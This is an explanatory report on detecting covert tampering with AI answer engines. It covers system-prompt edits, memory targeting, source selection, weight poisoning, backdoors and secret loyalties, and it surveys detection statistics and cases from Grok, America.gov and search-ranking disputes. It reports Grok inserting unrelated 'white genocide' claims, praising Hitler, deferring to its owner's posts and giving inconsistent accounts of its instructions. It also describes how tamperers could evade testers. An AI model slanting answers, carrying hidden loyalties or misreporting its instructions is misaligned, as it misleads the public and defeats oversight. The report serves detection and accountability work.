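# Detecting Covert Tampering with a Widely Trusted AI Answer Engine

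## What an AI answer engine is and where its answers can be altered

An AI answer engine is an AI assistant that people use to get direct answers to questions, often with web search built in. Well-known examples are ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok and Perplexity. Each uses a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict the next word or word fragment, and that writes a reply one fragment at a time. An answer engine gives the user a single finished reply rather than the list of links a conventional search engine provides, and the user does not see most of the choices behind that reply.

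OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in "DevDay 2026 Recap" (September 2026). *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 count of more than 700 million people using ChatGPT weekly, mostly for information or practical guidance. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week.

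Whoever controls an AI answer engine, or breaks into it, can change what a large part of the public reads on a subject. Covert tampering is a deliberate, undisclosed change that skews the engine's answers in favour of someone or some view. It can happen at several points between the question and the reply.

### The path of a question

Suppose a user asks, a week before a local vote, whether the town should stop adding fluoride to its drinking water. The provider's software first places a system prompt before the question. This prompt contains standing instructions on tone, safety and the use of tools, and users usually can't see it. Adding one sentence that tells the model to dwell on doubts about fluoride would tilt every answer on the subject. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) made a liberal and a conservative chatbot from the same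 model, GPT-3.5-turbo, by attaching hidden text to each input, without any retraining. On a standard political questionnaire, the unaltered model declined to take a stance on 76% of the questions, compared with 6% for the conservative version and none for the liberal one.

Many engines then add notes from the user's earlier conversations, such as their home town, job or political leaning. A tamperer could plant a false note, but it would be more useful to read the true ones and apply the fluoride instruction only to residents of the town that is about to vote. A tester elsewhere, with a new account, would get the ordinary answer.

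The software next turns the question into web search queries, collects results and passes a selection of text to the model, which writes its reply from that material and usually cites some of it. Dropping one site from the selection, or favouring another, changes the reply without any instruction to the model. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two fact-checking chatbots on GPT 5.1. They limited one to left-leaning news outlets and the other to right-leaning ones, and used the system prompt to give each a matching political persona. Both still labelled most headlines correctly. The left-leaning bot correctly labelled 88 to 91% of true headlines, and the right-leaning bot 80 to 86%. A tester who scored only factual accuracy would have seen a modest gap and could have missed the slant.

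The model that writes the reply consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and determine the probability of each next fragment of text. An attacker can change them through further training or by poisoning the original training data. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. An attacker can also train an altered model separately and swap it for the legitimate one. Crude edits to weights leave clear signs, such as blocks of zeros or a sudden drop in performance compared with saved copies. Careful poisoning may leave almost none. In one attack that Banerjee and Aarne describe, a language model given an exact description of the attack still failed to pick out the poisoned examples.

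Last, output filters check the draft and can block it, replace it or request another. A filter can block all answers on a subject or slant them by choosing among drafts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, generated at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model rated most persuasive. This selection added 2.3 percentage points to the persuasive effect of open-source models.

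The table gives a rough idea of access, speed and traces at each stage. The times assume that the tamperer already has the access.

| Stage | Who can reach it | Time to take effect | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Owner; employees with editing rights; an intruder with their credentials | Minutes | A readable sentence in the version history; a sudden shift in answers |
| User memory | Staff who run the memory store; anyone who gets into the account | Minutes for one user, days for a rule covering many | Odd notes in an account; answers that differ between accounts |
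| Search and choice of sources | Search engineers; an outside search supplier; a state that demands the removal of sites | Minutes to days | A different mix of cited sites |
| Weights | Training staff; data suppliers; outsiders who poison public data; an intruder who swaps the model | Hours to weeks for added training, months for poisoned original data | No readable text; differences from saved copies; suspicious training examples |
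| Output filters | Safety and policy staff; a state that presses for silence | Minutes to days | Refusals or stock phrases that cluster on one subject |

Banerjee and Aarne rate nation-states as the most likely attackers on a model's integrity and insiders as moderately likely. They single out executives, who can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. Version histories and access logs may expose an intruder or a junior employee, but the company holds those records, so an owner who orders a change can also withhold them. To detect tampering by the owner, or by a government pressuring the owner, the public depends mainly on evidence that outsiders can gather.

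### What counts as covert tampering

A company may openly decide how its engine should treat abortion or immigration, and publish the rules. The result may still be slanted, but critics can read the policy and customers can leave. Kwon and colleagues similarly argue in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that public scrutiny, market pressure and regulation may be able to deal with loyalties that a developer documents, but cannot deal with secret ones. An undisclosed instruction that contradicts the published policy is covert, however respectable the policy.

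Honest error differs from tampering because it is unintended. For example, a provider may retrain a model to be more concise and find that its answers on taxation have also moved to the left. An outsider may be unable to distinguish this shift from tampering.

Outsiders can also plant content on the web in the hope that an engine will find and repeat it. This leaves the engine itself unchanged, working as its makers intended but on bad material. Poisoned training data is harder to classify, because it lets outsiders change the model's weights. Banerjee and Aarne recount that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text into public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which gave users a way around the model's safety rules. That episode favoured no person or view, but the same method could be used to train a slant into the weights,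 and doing so deliberately is tampering, whether the person responsible is an insider or an outsider.

### Three grades of altered model

Banerjee and Aarne separate sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve an attacker. They divide subversion into three grades.

Systematic bias is the mildest form of tampering. The model leans the same way whenever a subject comes up, for instance towards the Chinese Communist Party. Banerjee and Aarne consider this straightforward to detect, since an evaluator need only ask about sensitive topics repeatedly. That seems right for a strong bias across many topics, but a bias of a few points on a single referendum would be harder to detect. They also concede that judging what counts as neutral is partly subjective.

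A backdoor is a behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears in the input. The trigger might be a code word, a company's name or a combination of clues about where the model is running. An engine with a backdoor could answer the fluoride question fairly unless the question named a certain town. Testers who ask the question repeatedly won't find the backdoor unless they happen to include the trigger.

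Banerjee and Aarne put the sophisticated secret loyalty at the top of the scale. A model with this kind of loyalty schemes for its attacker across many situations, needs no trigger and adapts to avoid discovery. They judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and agency for this, but expected that to change soon. Kwon and colleagues use "secret loyalty" more widely, for any model whose outputs or actions advance a particular actor's interests without disclosure. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises their scheme, which classifies such models by how broad the conditions are that activate the loyalty and how much freedom the model has in choosing how to act on it. A backdoor with one trigger and one fixed response ranks low on both. The wider definition suits answer engines better, because an engine can favour its owner without any grand strategy. Kwon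 and colleagues report that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and that these loyalties evade black-box audits, in which the auditor can only send questions and read answers.

### Why a small skew matters

In the largest experiments on how far a chatbot can move political opinion, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The commercial models in the final study moved opinion by roughly 9 to 12 points. A provider's training choices mattered more than a tenfold increase in computing power. The effects of two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their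 later training were more than three points apart, while the researchers expected the extra computing power to add 1.6 points. A month later, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, so user memory would be more useful to a tamperer for choosing victims and avoiding testers than for sharpening the argument.

These models were instructed to persuade, and a tamperer who wants to stay unnoticed must push less forcefully. Votes may also be harder to change than opinions on issues. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that in an American experiment before the 2024 presidential election, a roughly six-minute conversation shifted support for a candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. Nature Asia adds that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign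 is uncertain.

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested something closer to everyday use of an answer engine. They showed 2,004 Americans a mock page of search results on raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. All pages on a topic had the same balanced mix of results, but some also had a 100-word AI summary of those results that mentioned only benefits or only harms. Although the summary added no information to the results, it moved attitudes towards its side by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale, or a quarter of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely people's answers spread). Effects on support for regulation were weaker, and significant only for the summaries about harms. Selecting which information to include was enough to shift attitudes, so checking each sentence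 of an answer for truth will not expose this kind of skew.

Concealment makes a tamperer somewhat less influential but much harder to detect. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. When an ordinary search page ranked sponsored titles high, 22.4% of participants chose one. When a chatbot was instructed to promote those titles, 61.2% did. When the chatbot was also told to hide its intent, the figure fell to 40.7%, and participants' accuracy in identifying the promoted books fell from 17.9% to 9.5%. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that warning people that ChatGPT was biased against their own party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%, which gives a tamperer another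 reason to hide.

Users will not reliably report tampering. Jones and colleagues gave people an assistant that always argued for the wrong answer to questions of science, logic and probability. Participants who learned the right answer after each conversation soon grew wary and followed the assistant 21% of the time, compared with 48% for those who did not. Most people who ask an answer engine about fluoride do not learn the right answer afterwards either. Even suspicion may not help much, since Fisher and colleagues found that participants who recognised their chatbot's bias still moved towards it.

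Suppose a million undecided voters consult an engine, and a skew in its answers changes two votes in every hundred. That would change 20,000 votes. Each voter sees one plausible answer, so only someone who collects many answers and compares them with a baseline can detect the skew.

### What every detection method needs

The baseline for comparison is a record of how the engine answered before a suspected change, or of how a trusted reference copy answers. A record of the engine's answers that begins after the tampering already includes the skew, so recording needs to start before anyone suspects tampering.

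The tester also needs a measure of difference. For political questions this is usually slant, which is how far an answer leans towards one side on a stated scale. Measured slant depends heavily on how the question is asked. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested language models on 48 Swiss federal votes in the country's four national languages. Earlier research had found that models lean left on abstract questionnaires, but on these concrete proposals two models answered No 83% to 94% of the time, whatever the proposal's political direction. Consistency across languages ranged from 50% to 98%. A tester who changes the questionnaire or the language between two measurements may therefore find a large shift even if nobody has tampered with the engine.

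Even with everything held fixed, an engine rarely gives the same answer twice. The software picks each fragment of text partly at random, using the model's probabilities, and one early pick can change the rest of the reply. Search results also change by the hour. An unchanged engine could give 70 of 100 answers in favour of keeping fluoride one week and 62 of 100 the next, since chance alone would produce a gap of eight points or more nearly one time in four. With 1,000 answers a week and the same percentages, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 6,000 comparisons.

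The tester needs a rule for how much difference is too much, and any such rule will sometimes raise a false alarm, a signal of tampering where there was none. A common convention is to raise the alarm when chance would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. Someone who checks 20 topics a week under that rule will get an average of one false alarm a week from an untouched engine. Lowering the threshold to 0.25% for each topic reduces the chance of any false alarm in a given week to about 5%. When tampering is rare, false alarms can also far outnumber true ones. If one check in 1,000 coincides with real tampering and the test catches 80% of such cases, then 1,000 checks at the 5% threshold will produce about 50 false alarms and an average of 0.8 true ones.

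A stricter threshold lowers statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real change, and when a test with little power finds nothing, that is weak evidence that an engine has not been tampered with. Xu and colleagues calculated that they needed about 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations. This matches a rule of thumb that, with the 5% threshold, each group needs about 16/d² members, where d is the shift in standard deviations. Halving the shift quadruples the required group size, to 1,600 for a d of 0.1 and 6,400 for 0.05. Someone testing an engine counts answers instead of people, and answers are easy to collect, but 6,400 answers to one question measure the engine's lean on that question only.

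A gap that exceeds the threshold establishes drift, which is any change over time in the distribution of an engine's answers, whatever its cause. To find the cause, the tester can repeat the question with web search off, from a new account without memory, or through the developer interface, which usually leaves out the consumer product's system prompt. If the gap disappears when search is off, the tester can start by examining the sources. Evidence of whether somebody intended the change has to come from documents, logs and witnesses.

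## How altered AI answers have come to light

Most of the well-documented alterations of an answer engine involve Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk also owns the social network X, where users can ask Grok a question by tagging it in a post. Grok often replies publicly, so strangers can compare its answers, which they cannot do with private conversations in ChatGPT or Claude. Many of them already suspected interference. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), published by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that Musk offered Grok as an alternative to chatbots he considers left-leaning, and that programmers under his direction were working to remove "woke ideology" from its replies.

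### February 2025: an instruction that users could read

In February 2025, some users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and asked to see its reasoning. The reasoning mentioned an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported that the instruction was in Grok's system prompt, which xAI let users read.

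Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed this on X on 23 February. He wrote that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, believing it would help, and that Musk was not involved. The employee had come from OpenAI and, in Babuschkin's words, had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". xAI removed the sentence as soon as users pointed it out.

Users could catch this change without statistics or a baseline because they had the wording and the company confirmed it. The answers alone would have been much weaker evidence, since an engine that leaves Musk off a list of misinformers may just have read different articles. The account of who made the change and why still depends on Babuschkin's statement. Neither Nolan nor Czopek reports how long the sentence had been in place, so the number of answers it affected is unknown.

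Removing the sentence did not bring the old answers back. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), Grok's replies about Musk and Trump stayed softer than before, and its replies on climate change and Trump's approach to democracy became more cautious. In tests that April, it no longer named the two men as major sources of disinformation, although xAI maintained that the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suspected further training or adjustments to the model's output, but an ordinary model update or a change in the articles Grok was finding could have had the same effect. When someone called for openness about controls other than the prompt, Babuschkin replied "Good point". This was the most subtle change in Grok's answers that outsiders noticed in 2025, and nobody established its cause.

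### May 2025: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

On 14 May 2025 Grok began to answer unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide", the false claim that South Africa's white farmers are victims of an organised campaign of killing. Users who asked about a photograph of a dog, a baseball player's pay or how often the streaming service HBO had changed its name got long replies on the subject. The Decoder credits Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the *New York Times*, with documenting the pattern first, on the same day. The technology site Gizmodo and the broadcaster CNBC confirmed it independently.

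Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts that the replies stopped within hours and many were deleted. By then, users and reporters had saved screenshots. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before publishing an explanation late on 15 May. Without the screenshots, outsiders would have had little left to examine by that point.

Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reproduces part of xAI's statement, which said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone had changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X so that it would give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said the change was unauthorised, violated its policies and bypassed its review process. It promised stricter checks, a 24-hour monitoring team, and publication of its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers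 share code. It did not name the person responsible or disclose any consequences for them. The public never learned whether anyone senior had known of the change. Musk often makes similar claims about South Africa, and Platformer noted that he repeated several the next day, but that is only circumstantial evidence.

Grok gave conflicting accounts of its instructions. When CNBC asked whether its makers had programmed it to promote "white genocide", it answered no. But it gave the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the text of the altered prompt. Platformer warned against trusting such text, because chatbots make things up. A language model can write a plausible system prompt on request whether or not it has one. One check is to ask for the text in several new conversations. Wording that is identical each time probably comes from a real prompt, because invented wording tends to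 vary.

On 15 May Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The text that Grok gave Tufekci included an instruction to be sceptical of mainstream narratives, and The Decoder thought that Grok might have applied it to the Holocaust too, probably without anyone intending this. xAI did not say whether the two incidents were connected. By 21 May Grok was relying on mainstream scholarship on both subjects. If The Decoder's explanation is right, an instruction about one country also changed answers about another country's history, so a tester who asks about many subjects is more likely to catch such side effects than one who checks only the likely targets.

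### July 2025: antisemitic replies after an update

On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. xAI was by then publishing Grok's prompts, so reporters could read the new instructions. On 7 July the technology site The Verge reported that xAI had told Grok to treat viewpoints from the media as biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and wrote that people with Jewish surnames kept turning up in anti-white activism. Users noticed at once and took screenshots of posts that later disappeared. xAI took the bot offline for a time.

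xAI did not answer when PolitiFact asked what it was doing about hate speech. On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. Some of the worst replies did follow leading questions. One user, for instance, had asked which historical figure would best deal with the supposed problem. The experts whom Czopek consulted put more weight on Grok's instructions and on its training, which drew partly on posts from X. In June Musk had asked X users for "politically incorrect" facts to train the chatbot on, and many of the replies were false.

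On 12 July xAI apologised and gave a different explanation. It said a change to the software that feeds the bot had, for about 16 hours, added a set of old instructions no longer meant to be in use. One of them told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. If that is correct, the sentences reporters had read on GitHub were not the main cause, and the published prompt was only part of what the model received. Outsiders could not check this, which would have required running the same model on the same posts with and without the old instructions.

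Nothing suggests that anyone at xAI wanted Grok to praise Hitler, and xAI had published at least some of the new instructions, so the episode does not fit the definition of covert tampering well. It does show that when an owner openly tries to change an engine's politics, the change can have effects the owner did not intend, and outsiders may be unable to trace the cause even when the result is obvious.

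### Grok's searches for Musk's opinions

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July. Within two days users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's posts on X before answering a contested political question. They could see this because Grok 4 displayed the searches it made. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, reproduced the finding on 11 July. He asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. Grok searched for what Musk had posted on the subject and then answered "Israel".

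Willison also got Grok to repeat its system prompt, which included an instruction to find sources representing all sides of a controversy but none to consult Musk. His best guess was that nobody had intended the behaviour. He suggested that the model had information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, so when asked for its opinion, it looked for Musk's. When he asked which side *one* should support, Grok showed no search for Musk's posts. A few days later xAI gave much the same explanation and changed the prompt.

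The searches Grok 4 displayed revealed that it was deferring to Musk. Inspecting only the prompt would have cleared it, and plenty of untampered models might also have answered "Israel". Whether anything in Grok 4's training had encouraged this deference remains unknown.

### America.gov, September 2026

The US government launched the chatbot America.gov on 29 September 2026. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House's National Design Studio built the chatbot and that the General Services Administration, which manages services for other federal agencies, runs it. The chatbot uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and takes its answers from about 29,000 government websites.

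Journalists tested the chatbot within hours by asking about President Trump's best-known false claims. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026), an Associated Press report, found that it at first answered that official sources showed no fraud large enough to change the 2020 result. For *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (2026), Legum asked it a question about grocery prices in the morning and again in the afternoon. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) describes how Axios had staff in several states try it on 30 September. CNN's fact-checker Daniel Dale compared its answers on the first and second days, and Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) summarised his findings. The news agency AFP made a similar comparison in The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking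 Trump* (2026). Together, the reports give a messier sequence than the one many accounts describe, in which the chatbot answered on the first day and refused on the second.

| When (US Eastern time) | Subject | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September, morning | Grocery prices | Answered, contradicting Trump | Legum |
| 29 September, while Trump was still speaking at the launch | The 2020 election; Trump's impeachments and felony convictions | Refused as "political questions" | Weissert |
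| 29 September, afternoon | Grocery prices | Refused | Legum |
| 29 September, evening | Similar claims by Trump | Answered again | Legum |
| 30 September, morning | The 2020 election | Refused for two Axios staff, answered for a colleague in Arkansas | Lotz |
| 30 September, by 10:30 a.m. | Whether Trump inherited the worst inflation in history | Refused | Raw Story |
| 30 September, hour not given | Whether inflation under Biden was the worst ever | Answered, contradicting Trump | The Straits Times |
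| 30 September, late afternoon | The 2020 election, the Capitol attack and Obama's birthplace | Answered again | Lotz |

Dale wrote that the administration "appears to have changed" the chatbot, while Raw Story's headline stated this as fact. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information. The General Services Administration had not replied to questions about the chatbot's guardrails when Lotz's article appeared, and the chatbot refused to reveal its instructions. On 1 October, AFP still described the cause as unclear.

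David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal Office of Personnel Management, offered Lotz several innocent explanations. A question may be so close to the model's limit for "too political" that whether it gets answered is a matter of chance. Gemini and Grok may treat the same question differently. The site also reuses some answers for up to two hours, so two people asking at the same moment could get replies generated at different times. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that chance might be responsible, but added that the guardrails could be aligning the output with what the president or his party wants.

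Stored answers can explain why colleagues got different replies, but not what first produced a stored refusal. If chance were the whole explanation, answers and refusals should have been mixed together at every hour. If each reply were a coin toss between the two, three answers followed by three refusals would come up once in 64 tries, and ten followed by ten about once in a million. The journalists asked too few times, and in too many different wordings, to get odds near one in a million. The first day's replies still look more like the result of a change to the instructions or to a filter than like chance, because the Associated Press got the same stock phrase on several subjects soon after receiving a full answer on one of them. The mixed results of the next morning fit a partial or reversed change, but they fit chance or a difference between the two models about as well.

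Even proof that the answers were adjusted would not show why. The operator of a website about passports and Medicare might reasonably keep it out of election disputes, and could publish a rule saying so. The White House's statement mentioned no such rule. Caution about elections also would not easily explain a refusal to give grocery prices from the government's own statistics.

One team could have settled much of this on the day with a script that sent the same few questions every ten minutes from several places and recorded the time and full text of each reply.

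### Why the known cases are a poor sample

These changes came to light within hours or days largely because they were easy to see. In February 2025 users could read the offending sentence. In May and July the replies were so strange that one screenshot was enough to alert people. America.gov contradicted a president in front of reporters who were testing whether it would, and then stopped doing so. Grok's prominence in the record is only weak evidence that xAI interferes with its engine more than its rivals do with theirs, because Grok answers in public and has a famous owner with well-known opinions. An equally crude change to a private assistant could take longer to surface.

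A more careful tamperer could have made most of the same changes with far less risk. If the May instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa and had asked for slightly more emphasis on attacks against white farmers, baseball fans would not have noticed it, and each reply would have looked like a defensible choice of emphasis. Further training could have built the February instruction into the model's weights, leaving no written instruction to find. Two computer scientists interviewed by the news site 404 Media about the May case pointed to the system prompt because editing it is the quick way to change a chatbot's output if one does not care about side effects. A slower method is to find the parts of a model that represent a concept and amplify them. Anthropic did this openly in 2024, when it released a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. The result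 was intentionally comical, but the method needs no hidden instruction. Platformer expected interventions to become subtler, more relevant to the question and more personal.

The lack of proven subtle cases is therefore weak evidence of how many there have been. Suppose outsiders have a 5% chance of noticing any one subtle alteration. If 13 had taken place, the chance that nobody had noticed any of them would still be about half. With 58, it would be just over 5%. The true chance of detection could be much higher or lower than 5%, and it can't be estimated from news reports, because they cover only the alterations that someone noticed. Estimating it requires trials in which researchers plant alterations of known size and count how many the testers miss.

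## How manipulation of search rankings was detected

Several search engines and social networks have faced accusations of secretly ranking content to favour their owners. The evidence about Grok and America.gov came mostly from screenshots and company statements, but in two of the ranking cases, regulators obtained the company's own records and courts then tested the evidence. In others, outsiders relied on what they could measure from their own computers.

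### Google Shopping

Google has offered price comparison in parts of Europe since about 2004, first as Froogle and later as Google Shopping. Such services collect offers for a product from many online shops, and they depend heavily on visitors from Google's ordinary search results. Google therefore ranks the sites it competes with. According to the EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court* (2021), Google showed its own product results in boxes with pictures, usually at or near the top of the page, while rivals could appear only as plain blue links. Google also ran rivals' links through "adjustment" algorithms, notably one called Panda, which pushed down sites with little original content. It did not apply these algorithms to its own service, which had much the same weakness. Users could see the boxes but not this exemption, and the European Commission, which enforces EU competition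 law, found that consumers generally did not know the boxes followed different rules.

A Google rival, the British comparison site Foundem, was the first to notice. Shivaun and Adam Raff launched the site in June 2006. According to MyJoyOnline's *The couple who took on Google and cost tech giant £2bn*, they were monitoring its positions on Google and saw them collapse almost immediately, while other search engines kept ranking it normally. The Raffs assumed that a spam filter had misfired, and for 2006 they may have been right, since the conduct the European Commission later condemned began in January 2008. They began to suspect something worse only at the end of 2008, when Google still would not lift the penalty even though a television programme had just named Foundem the best price comparison site in the UK.

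Foundem learned little by asking Google directly. Google's advertising system had penalised Foundem at about the same time as its search engine. The Register's *When algorithms attack, does Google hear you scream?* (2009) recounts that Google confirmed, after a year of argument and lobbying, that an algorithm had imposed the advertising penalty and that staff could exempt a site from it. Google then exempted Foundem's advertisements but left the search penalty in place, and Foundem could prove that it had been demoted but could not prove the reason.

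The European Commission, which had the power to compel answers, began receiving formal complaints in November 2009. Its *Antitrust* (2017), which announced a fine of €2.42 billion, lists as evidence internal documents, questionnaires to several hundred companies and 5.2 terabytes of actual search results, covering about 1.7 billion queries. Investigators could use those results to calculate where rivals had ranked. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average on page four, whereas the ten results on page one received about 95% of clicks and the first result on page two about 1%. High results might attract clicks only because they are better, so the Commission also relied on evidence that moving the top result to third place cut its clicks by about half.

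The Commission tracked rankings over time with the Sistrix Visibility Index, a private company's weekly score of how often and how high a site appears in Google's results. The index already existed because website owners care about their rankings, so the Commission could use it as a baseline. The judgment describes nine graphs that compare the index with clicks from Google for comparison sites in Britain, Germany and France. The index and the clicks moved closely together, and over the period most sites lost between 50% and 93% of their clicks. The exception was the German site idealo.de, to which Google had never applied Panda. Idealo.de is a natural control, but a weak one, because it is a single site and its quality could also explain its traffic if Google had not applied Panda to it because it was better than its rivals.

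Google did not dispute that clicks to rivals had fallen overall, but argued that shoppers had moved to platforms such as Amazon. It offered a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. The court found the comparison inadequate and noted that the raw figures behind it also showed declines. Because Google could not separate the effect of better platforms from that of its own algorithms, the court did not accept its explanation. However, the Commission accepted that traffic to rivals had stayed stable overall in Italy and the Netherlands, and in Denmark and Poland it found a decline only after leaving out one large site in each country.

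EU law bans this kind of abuse regardless of fault, so the Commission did not have to prove that anyone had designed Panda to hurt competitors. It did quote an internal email in which the stated aim of the prominent boxes was to "dramatically increase traffic". The ruling establishes unequal treatment and its effects, but is weaker evidence about motive. In *Google and Alphabet v Commission (Google Shopping)* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained that the General Court had annulled only the finding of harmful effects in the markets for general search. It rejected Google's appeal eight years after Foundem had closed.

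The Digital Markets Act, a newer law, has shortened the process. It forbids the largest platforms to rank their own services more favourably than similar ones from other companies. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), the investigation began in March 2024 and the decision came in July 2026, about 28 months later. The first case took more than six and a half years from the opening of proceedings. Of the €890 million, €460 million was for favouring Google's own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* explains that the Commission no longer had to show harm to rivals. It only had to compare how prominently Google displayed its own services and similar ones, and much of that is visible on the page. Google may still appeal.

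### Naver

Naver, South Korea's largest search engine, also runs an online marketplace, Smart Store, whose listings compete with those of other marketplaces in Naver's shopping search. The case against Naver resembled the one against Google until it reached the highest court. The table's dates for Naver come from IFLR's *South Korea*, Wolters Kluwer's *A Cursory Overview of Self-Preferencing in Korea* and Lee's *Naver secures top-court reversal on South Korea self-preferencing ruling* (2025).

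| Step | Google Shopping (EU) | Naver shopping search (South Korea) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the alleged conduct | January 2008 | About February 2012 |
| Start of official interest | Complaints from November 2009 | First inquiry in May 2013; new case after the Google Shopping decision |
| Regulator's decision | June 2017: €2.42 billion fine | October 2020, with a formal order in January 2021: 26.6 billion won fine (about $19 million) |
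| First court | November 2021: upheld almost everything | December 2022: upheld the decision |
| Highest court | September 2024: rejected Google's appeal | October 2025: overturned the ruling and sent the case back |

The Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) found that Naver had repeatedly adjusted its algorithm, given its own services a weighting of 1.5 and applied unfavourable criteria to competitors, Joo reported in the newspaper Asia Economy. It also found that Naver's share of the market had risen from 12.7% to 26.2% in three years. The rise in share is weak evidence of manipulation, because a better or cheaper service could have grown as fast. The weighting is much stronger evidence, but outsiders can hardly ever establish such a fact. Suppose Naver scores a rival's listing at 100 and its own at 70. The weighting raises Naver's score to 105 and moves its listing ahead. A shopper sees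 only the order, which would be the same if Naver's listing had earned 105 on its merits.

Naver replied that it had improved its shopping search more than 50 times, partly to keep results varied and give small sellers exposure, and that the revisions had nothing to do with excluding anyone, according to Asia Economy's *Naver Responds to Fair Trade Commission Fine*. The Supreme Court addressed this point and held that the KFTC could not infer anticompetitive intent from five changes it had picked out of dozens, according to a legal summary published by IFLR1000.

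The court's objection is statistically sound. If Naver made 50 changes for innocent reasons and each was equally likely to help or hurt its marketplace, about 25 would help, and an investigator could easily find five striking examples. Counting how many of the 50 helped would be more informative, since chance alone would produce 35 or more only about once in 300 times. Even that result could have an innocent explanation, such as a habit of testing changes mainly on Naver's own listings, and investigators would also need a fair way to decide which changes count as helpful.

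In a companion case about video search, according to Digital Today, the KFTC accused Naver of overhauling its algorithm in August 2017 and giving information about the new one to its own service, NaverTV, but not to rivals such as AfreecaTV. The KFTC also objected to extra points for some of NaverTV's videos. The Seoul High Court cancelled the sanction for withholding information but, Asia Economy reported, upheld the objection to the extra points. The Supreme Court then rejected both grounds. Lee (2026) reported in *Naver self-preferencing case resumes in South Korea after Supreme Court remand* that the shopping case was back before the Seoul High Court in April 2026. Naver's success does not mean its rankings were neutral. The regulator had the code and years of records, but the Supreme Court still considered its proof of intent inadequate.

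### X's delayed links

The fastest detection needed no legal powers. In August 2023, X was delaying links to certain sites by about five seconds. Every link posted on X passes through its shortening service, t.co, which records the click and forwards the reader. Anyone can request a t.co address and time the forwarding separately from the loading of the destination page.

Silicon Republic's *X reportedly delays links to sites Elon Musk dislikes* (2023) credits a user of the programmers' forum Hacker News with discovering the delays on 15 August. The *Washington Post* confirmed them with its own analysis the same day. The affected sites included the *New York Times*, Reuters, Facebook, Instagram, Bluesky and Substack. The Verge (2023) relayed the user's statement that the delay on *New York Times* links dated from 4 August, which would mean it lasted 11 days before becoming public. The Washington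 Times (2023) listed sites that opened with little or no delay, among them Fox News, the *Washington Post* and Mastodon, another rival network. These sites served as a comparison group, because a general fault in t.co would have slowed them too. Mastodon's inclusion also means X was not slowing every competitor.

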